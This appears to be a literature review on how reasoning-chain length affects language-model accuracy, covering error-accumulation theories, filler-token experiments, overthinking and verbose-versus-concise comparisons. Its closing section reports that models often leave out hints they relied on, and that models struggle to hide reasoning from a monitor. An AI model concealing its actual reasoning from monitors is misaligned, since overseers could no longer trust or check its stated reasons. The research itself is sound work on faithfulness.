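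For Wu and colleagues, the chance of a mistake in a step depends on how much work it involves. Guo and colleagues add the step's position. As the chain grows, they argue, the model spreads its attention over more text and reads its latest state less precisely. With the values they use for GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake is 2% plus 0.1% for each step already taken, so it reaches 4% by the twentieth step. The chance of a chain of d steps with no mistake is then at most:

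exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

Under the formula, accuracy falls to 50% at about 22 steps. With a constant 2% chance of error at each step, it would take about 35. The researchers call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon, and their estimates for the twelve models range from 19 to 31. The formula matches GPT-4o's results well, with 78% accuracy at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, but the researchers had fitted its parameters to the same results.

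The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the models on puzzles deeper than 20 moves. In the last test, the model could call a program that solves the puzzle exactly.

| Model | Unaided | Encouraged to reason longer | Told the smallest number of moves | With a solver | Horizon (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 19.0 | 22.1 | 78.3 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8 | 28.5 | 33.4 | 87.9 | 28 |
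| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 89.7 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 41.3 | 93.6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 45.9 | 93.1 | 29 |

Across the twelve models, accuracy was 17–42% unaided and 76–94% with the solver. The gap measures how much a model can gain by handing the whole puzzle to a perfect program, which Guo and colleagues describe as an upper limit on the benefit of tools. It doesn't explain why the unaided models failed.

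The paper's abstract describes extended reasoning as degrading accuracy, but depth in these results is a property of the puzzle. Accuracy fell because deeper puzzles need more moves, and a model cannot solve a 30-move puzzle in ten moves. The closest test of whether a longer chain on the same puzzle does harm is the prompt that encouraged longer reasoning. It raised accuracy slightly for all twelve models, by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which is within the noise. The reasoning model o3-mini has the highest horizon, and Guo and colleagues suggest that its way of searching at answering time extends its range, which would mean that more reasoning helped.

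The evidence about attention is also indirect. Guo and colleagues estimated that one attention layer in GPT-4o could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, far more than the roughly 2^44 orderings of 16 items, so they concluded that total capacity is not the limit. They argue instead that the usable information per step declines. In five open models, attention spread out as the chain grew, and accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But attention spread and accuracy both change with depth, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. By their own calculation, the measured spreading accounts for about 11% of the growth in error that the theory needs. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to key tokens, which they did not measure.

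If attention does weaken in this way, any added text would weaken it, whether or not the text was useful. Very long filler lowered accuracy for DeepSeek V3 and for most of the models that Jang and colleagues tested, which would fit this explanation. In the puzzles, however, the harm still comes through the content, because the model misreads its last state and writes down a wrong one. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon at about 28, so the weakening would have to depend on distance from the start of the text rather than on the size of the window.

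### Where the predictions differ

The theories differ on how the best length depends on the model. According to Wu and colleagues, a stronger model does best with fewer steps. In the theory of Nadgir and colleagues, more training data lowers the error by the same factor at every length, so the best length stays the same unless the model's representation of its input changes. The results from the GPT-2 networks and the Qwen models support Wu and colleagues. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also found a best number of reasoning tokens on a variety of logic and state-tracking tasks and for a variety of models, including some trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Such training might lengthen the best chain if it teaches models to repair their mistakes, which would make extra steps less risky, but none of the formulas above accounts for repairs.

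Theories also disagree about whether hard problems are necessarily those with long chains. Nadgir and colleagues deny it, because the benefit of reasoning in their formula depends on the number of possible answers and not on the number of steps. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because at the best number of options per choice, the number of steps is 2 ln(N)/d, where N is now the number of possible answers. The number of steps therefore still grows with N, though only logarithmically.

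Some evidence suggests that, for many questions, accuracy does not peak at a particular reasoning length. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared many prompts that ask for shorter reasoning and found that each question has a threshold length. Models succeeded if the chain was longer than the threshold and failed if it was shorter. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply pairs of numbers, with six chains for each of 40 pairs at every size. With up to six digits in each number, the model was always right regardless of the chain's length, and with more than 12 digits it was almost always wrong. On several AIME 2024 problems, by contrast, its accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell.

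This fits the three zones of Chen and colleagues, because length can only matter much for questions that a model sometimes gets right. It fits less well with the idea that each extra step adds a fixed risk of error, since the longest chains on six-digit numbers should then have failed at least occasionally. Either the model's errors were extremely rare or it corrected them.

Results that pool different questions cannot settle whether there is a best reasoning length. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* found that the accuracy of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K peaked at two or three steps and then fell, more steeply for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models than for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones. The paper treats further steps as redundant because most of these problems need no more than three, but accuracy may have fallen because the models took more steps on harder problems.

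Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish their theory from the others by training a model on solutions of the ideal length. They reasoned that the model should improve by at least five points if the difficulty of the steps were the only problem, and they expected less than three. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 0.9 points after training on 5,000 such solutions. This is weak evidence, since the five-point figure was their own estimate and does not appear in the theory of Wu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a small model may need far more than 5,000 examples.

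A more direct test would insert irrelevant text between the steps of a correct solution. If mistakes in the steps cause the decline in accuracy, the padding should do little harm, because it adds no new step to get wrong. If the cause is instead that attention weakens with distance, accuracy should fall as the padding grows.

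## Whether the decline refutes the added-computation account

The fall in accuracy with longer reasoning contradicts only the least plausible version of the added-computation account, in which each token adds processing and so more tokens never do harm. The other versions have more trouble explaining why the size of the change in accuracy, and sometimes its direction, depends on the content of the tokens.

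### The argument and its weak premise

The refutation has three steps:

1. If reasoning tokens help only by adding computation, more tokens never lower accuracy.
2. In some experiments, more tokens lowered accuracy.
3. Reasoning tokens therefore do not help only by adding computation.

Experiments do show that accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer. When Ghosal and colleagues kept adding "Wait" to a small model's chains of thought, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 17 points. Gema and colleagues found that Claude models miscounted fruit more often when given larger reasoning budgets.

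The argument that the decline refutes the added-computation account assumes that added computation can never hurt, which is doubtful. The account explains where the gains come from, but extra tokens could also lower accuracy in other ways. Suppose that n filler tokens raise accuracy by 30 × (1 − e^(−n/50)) points, and that each token also lowers it by 0.01 points because it draws attention away from the question. The net gain peaks at 27 points after about 205 tokens, falls to 20 points at 1,000 tokens and disappears at 3,000. Accuracy rises and then falls even though all of the benefit comes from added computation.

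The theorems about what transformers can compute do not rule out a decline in a trained model's accuracy as its reasoning gets longer. Under these theorems, a network with more tokens can do at least as much as before, but its parameters can be chosen to suit the longer text, for example so that it ignores surplus tokens. A trained model has fixed parameters and may never have learned to ignore surplus tokens.

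It helps to separate three versions of the account:

- **No-harm version:** each token adds useful computation, so accuracy never falls as the number of tokens grows.
- **Capacity version:** each token makes computation available, but a model may fail to use it, or use it badly.
- **Crowding version:** tokens help by adding computation, but each one also has a cost that does not depend on what it says, for instance because it makes the context more crowded.

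The decline in accuracy contradicts only the version of the account in which extra computation never does harm. Ghosal and colleagues reject that version as "the simplistic belief that more computation inherently leads to better reasoning outcomes". They describe the belief as widespread, but few researchers seem to have defended it in this strict form. Even Muennighoff and colleagues, whose work on budget forcing did much to popularise longer reasoning, reported that the gains levelled off.

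The table sets out what each version and the content account predict for each type of study.

| Type of study | No-harm version | Capacity version | Crowding version | Content account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer worked examples in the prompt | Gain or no change | Gain if the model writes a longer chain and can use it | Gain, then loss if the chain gets very long | Gain if the added steps show useful working |
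| Filler between question and answer | Gain or no change at any length | Gain only in models that have learned to use it, and on parallel work | Gain, then loss at great length | No gain |
| Forcing a model to continue | Gain or no change | Varies by model | Gain, then loss, whatever word the experimenter adds | Gain if the new text fixes mistakes, loss if it rejects right answers |
| One very long chain or a vote among normal ones | Long chain no worse than a normal one | Varies by model | Long chain worse | Depends on what the long chain says |
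| Cutting chains short | Stopping early never helps | Varies by model | Losses grow with the amount of surplus text | Losses occur where the text argues against a right answer |
| Questions with distractors | Gain or no change | Varies by model | Same cost per token as on plain questions | Loss where the chain takes up the distractor |
| Same reasoning in more words | Gain or no change | Gain or no change | Gain, then loss | Little change |

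The capacity version makes few firm predictions because it is compatible with almost any result in a model that has not learned to use extra tokens. The fall in accuracy therefore neither refutes nor supports it. Its most testable claim is that a model that has learned to use extra tokens will benefit from them regardless of their content.

### Filler gains that fade

Pfau and colleagues defend the capacity version of this account for filler tokens. They conclude that extra tokens "can provide computational benefits independent of token choice", but found that their networks learned to use dots only when given suitable training data. Ramji and colleagues similarly describe filler as expanding "the model's effective computation in the forward pass".

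Before the recent results, one commenter on *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* argued that filler should always be neutral or harmful, because a fixed string contains no information about the question and can't carry a result from one forward pass to the next. Another commenter replied that the model could still work on the question at the filler positions. The first commenter accepted this in principle but expected such a benefit to appear in nearly all models or none, whereas only GPT-4 had shown one. The reply was that GPT-4 might be just large enough to have learned to use filler this way in pretraining.

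Later results favour the reply, since filler helps some large models but not others. Changing DeepSeek V3's internal states at the filler dots also changed its answer. The capacity version is therefore at least partly right about filler.

However, Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can still solve only highly parallel problems, even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input length. This is because dots make the computation larger but not deeper, and its size stays polynomial in the input length. Determining whether two points in a network are connected, for example, is thought to be beyond such a transformer. The capacity version therefore can't explain the gains from long written chains on problems like this by treating the chains as rows of dots.

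The crowding version fits the results for very long filler. Brauer and colleagues found that gains grew with length, flattened and then shrank, and most of Jang and colleagues' models fell to chance accuracy after several thousand spaces. A plausible cause is that the filler draws attention away from the question. In DeepSeek V3, ten dots were enough to do this, yet filler of every length tested raised accuracy on the equations task. Less direct attention to the question may therefore do no harm as long as the dots pass the necessary information to the answer position.

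Neither version explains why the type of filler matters. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model needs "a non-disruptive token sequence, not specific content", because only the scrambled sequences worked less well. Baherwani and colleagues found larger differences between fillers in Qwen3-235B. When the model counted variables in code, 50 tokens of animal names followed by 50 tokens of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animal names alone. With the order reversed, the model did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. Both sequences contained the same tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference.

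Baherwani and colleagues add that inserted tokens also change positions and attention patterns, and they "do not attribute uplift to extra computation alone". Their blocked-attention experiment supports this caution, because some gains remained when the filler could not attend to the question. Filler can also change a model's habits. One commenter on *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* asked GPT-3.5 for a poem that didn't rhyme. The model succeeded in one of six attempts, but in four of five when about 30 lines of the letter "a" came first. The samples are tiny, but extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference.

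### Losses that depend on what the chain says

If the crowding version explained the whole decline, extra tokens would lower accuracy by about the same amount on any question, regardless of their wording. Four kinds of evidence help test this.

With code distractors, larger budgets lowered the accuracy of all three Claude models and raised that of all three OpenAI models. This difference is not decisive, because the OpenAI models started lower and had more to gain from extra reasoning. The results on questions worded like famous paradoxes are harder to explain by crowding, because adding irrelevant sentences lengthened the context but tended to raise accuracy in the controlled set-up. Gema and colleagues think the sentences disguised the puzzle. In their view, longer reasoning can "amplify flawed problem-solving strategies rather than refining them". This explanation depends on content rather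 than crowding.

Other research links overthinking to the content of the question. Guan and colleagues cite work on missing premises, where a question leaves out a fact the model needs. Hu and colleagues report that overthinking often begins when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. They also cite evidence for the capacity version. Models' internal states can contain signals that an answer is right, but the models do not reliably use those signals to stop reasoning.

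Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking the end marker gave worse results on all three benchmarks when they added no word than when they added "Wait". This suggests that the wording matters, although the chains may also have differed in length. In most of the cases Zhou and colleagues examined where a forced model lost a right answer, it had explicitly argued against that answer. Crowding might make such arguments more likely, but it doesn't explain why a model would challenge its right answer rather than repeat it.

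When the small model was forced to produce one long chain, it scored far below a vote among several normal chains with the same total length. This result counts against the no-harm version of the added-computation account, but the crowding version predicts it, because each separate chain has its own short context. The content account can also explain the result, since the long chain was full of repeated doubt.

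Zhou and colleagues found that extra reasoning began, at a shorter length on easier problems, to lose more right answers than it gained. This could happen because the model had solved the problem and started to invent doubts, but the crowding version also predicts it. In the numerical example above, a harder problem whose benefit arrives ten times as slowly moves the peak from 205 tokens to about 900, with no change in the harm per token.

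The amount of surplus text is a more useful test, because under the crowding version, more of it should lower accuracy more. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that R1-VL wrote about 18 lines after its first right answer, while DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide whether to reason quickly or slowly, wrote about five. The paper warns that models that wrote less surplus text still lost right answers. Guan and colleagues' results do not fit the crowding version either, since MATH-500 had the most surplus reasoning and the smallest loss. These comparisons are rough because the models and questions also differ in other ways.

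Zhou, Rong and Lin had chains continue from a right answer, and their results point more clearly to content as the cause. The losses were concentrated at a few starting points. Chains continued from the other starting points under the same rules almost always kept the right answer, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. Crowding could still do more damage where the model was only barely right at the start.

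### More words for the same plan

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate length from content. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired a short and a long answer by the same model to the same question. The long answer had at least 1.5 times as many tokens, and both had to follow the same reasoning plan. A program masked the numbers, and a language model then judged whether the plans matched. The models wrote all of the text and the researchers did not edit it, so these chains avoid the unfamiliarity of dots and forced continuations.

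The table shows how much more accurate the long answers were than the short ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Wang and Reid repeated the judging with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check whether the result depended on the judge.

| Group of models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
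| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, using more words for the same plan made almost no difference to accuracy. Wang and Reid found that longer answers from Qwen3-4B were less accurate overall, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and correctness, but the correlation was about zero among answers with the same plan. This is good evidence that much of the apparent harm from length in ordinary samples comes from how a model approaches the problem on a given attempt.

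Wang and Reid's claim that changing the judge only sharpened the result is true of the DeepSeek group, but the models without reasoning training went from no effect to a loss. On GSM8K, some of these models gained from longer answers, by as much as 7.9 points.

The pairing also tends to leave out harmful overthinking, because a model that abandons a right answer may do so by changing its approach, and then the long answer no longer matches the plan of the short one. It does show that a wordier version of the same approach does little harm, which limits how much crowding can reduce accuracy at ordinary lengths. MATH-500 also leaves little room for gains, because many reasoning models already solve most of it.

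Wang and Reid had a language model label what the extra text contained, without telling it which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common in pairs where only the long answer was right than in pairs where only the short one was. Checking was more common when only the long answer was right, at least for the DeepSeek group and some other reasoning models. The two answers in a pair therefore differed in content as well as length, even though they followed the same plan.

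Wang and Reid ran an experiment close to the padding test that would distinguish accumulated mistakes from weakening attention. They padded concise solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning, to match the length of detailed solutions. Across six models, accuracy with the padding was between 2.5 points lower and 4.9 points higher than with the concise solution alone. Reasoned text of similar length beat the padded text by 2 to 25 points. The padding thus had little effect, but the padded solutions averaged only about 119 words. Weakening attention may matter only in chains that are many times longer.

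Wang and Reid conclude that the gains come mainly from content, and they reject an account based purely on length. They also think well-written elaboration adds a little, because detailed rewrites of a solution often beat concise ones by one to four points even when both contained the same calculations.

### What no experiment fully separates

An experimenter can add computation without content, for example by inserting a row of dots, but cannot add content without computation, because the model has to process every token it reads or writes. Filler tests can therefore measure some of what added computation achieves alone, but no comparable test exists for content.

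Two chains of the same length also cause different computation if their content differs. If a model writes "340", the next pass can use that number. If it writes "Wait", the following passes are likely to check for a mistake. Any effect of content is therefore also an effect of the computation it causes.

Wang and Reid acknowledge that their results do not rule out accounts in which "different token sequences provide different computational affordances", meaning some texts let a model do more useful processing than others. They also say that behavioural experiments may never sharply separate useful prose from useful computation. Looking inside a model may help, as swapping the stored states at filler positions did for DeepSeek V3. But swapping states in a written chain of reasoning changes the information and the later computation together.

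An account in which the value of computation depends on the text can be consistent with all this evidence, but it no longer competes with the content account. The dispute was over whether the same number of other tokens would have helped as much, and this revised account allows for the possibility that they might not. The same applies to the reply that written steps add serial computation. They do so because the next pass reads the result of the last one, which is the content account's claim. Wang and Reid define their computation hypothesis in terms of serial computation, but filler that an experimenter inserts adds only parallel computation, so its failure to help is weak evidence against their hypothesis.

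### The same standard for findings that longer is better

If changes in content make a fall in accuracy poor evidence against the added-computation account, they also make a rise poor evidence for it. Jin and colleagues reported the best-known rise, but their extra steps included equations, checks and summaries of progress. Wang and Reid object that these additions may have provided useful structure as well as length.

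Wang and Reid tried to reproduce the benefit with tighter controls. They rewrote models' solutions in concise and detailed forms, checked that the two forms expressed the same reasoning, masked the numbers and had a model give the answer. The detailed form did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but that total includes any combination where at least one of two checking methods showed a gain. Where both methods applied, both showed a gain in only 12 of 20 combinations, and several of those gains were within the margin of error.

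Two of the tasks that Jin and colleagues used are more informative. Detailed solutions raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points on joining the last letters of names, but lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 20.6 points on tracking a flipped coin. If the benefit came from length alone, it should not turn into a loss of that size on another short task, though the two results also come from different models.

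The gap between detailed and concise solutions grew about threefold when Wang and Reid replaced every number with a placeholder. They take this as evidence that the detailed prose helps in ways that don't depend on the numbers. But a concise solution without its numbers contains almost nothing, so the comparison is partly between some reasoning and none. Wang and Reid describe the experiment as a stress test and do not treat the larger gap as a measure of the normal effect.

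The other accuracy gains are similarly limited as evidence for added computation. Many-step examples led models to write different solutions as well as longer ones, and budget forcing added a word that can prompt a correction. Gains from filler are the cleanest evidence for added computation, though they are much smaller than the gains from written reasoning.

### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

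Lanham and colleagues ran their filler test to find out whether a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer. If dots had worked as well as words, the model could have been doing the useful computation without writing it down. On AQuA the dots recovered none of the gain from the written chain, so the model's answers there depended on the text in some way.

The decline does not show that the text states the model's reasons. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is C, and the model writes a plausible derivation that ends in C. If you cut the derivation, the model might answer B, so the answer depends on the text. But the model may have written the derivation because of the hint, which the text never mentions. Brauer and colleagues review experiments of this kind, in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used. The rate at which they mentioned them was often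 below 20% in some settings but much higher in others. The learned tokens of Ramji and colleagues are a clearer case, because the model used them even though no reader could tell what they meant.

A model that can compute while writing only dots may still use its written reasoning for some steps and its internal states for others. Researchers can also sometimes recover a model's working when the text doesn't show it. Brauer and colleagues used a program to list the words and numbers that the internal states at the dots most resembled, and a second language model to interpret the list. Depending on the model and task, this recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the examples that the first model had answered correctly.

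A chain of thought is most likely to contain the steps a model relies on when the problem has more dependent steps than the model can handle in one pass. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument that models solving such problems struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor without significant help. Even then, the chain may include the results the model needed but not its reasons for choosing one method over another.
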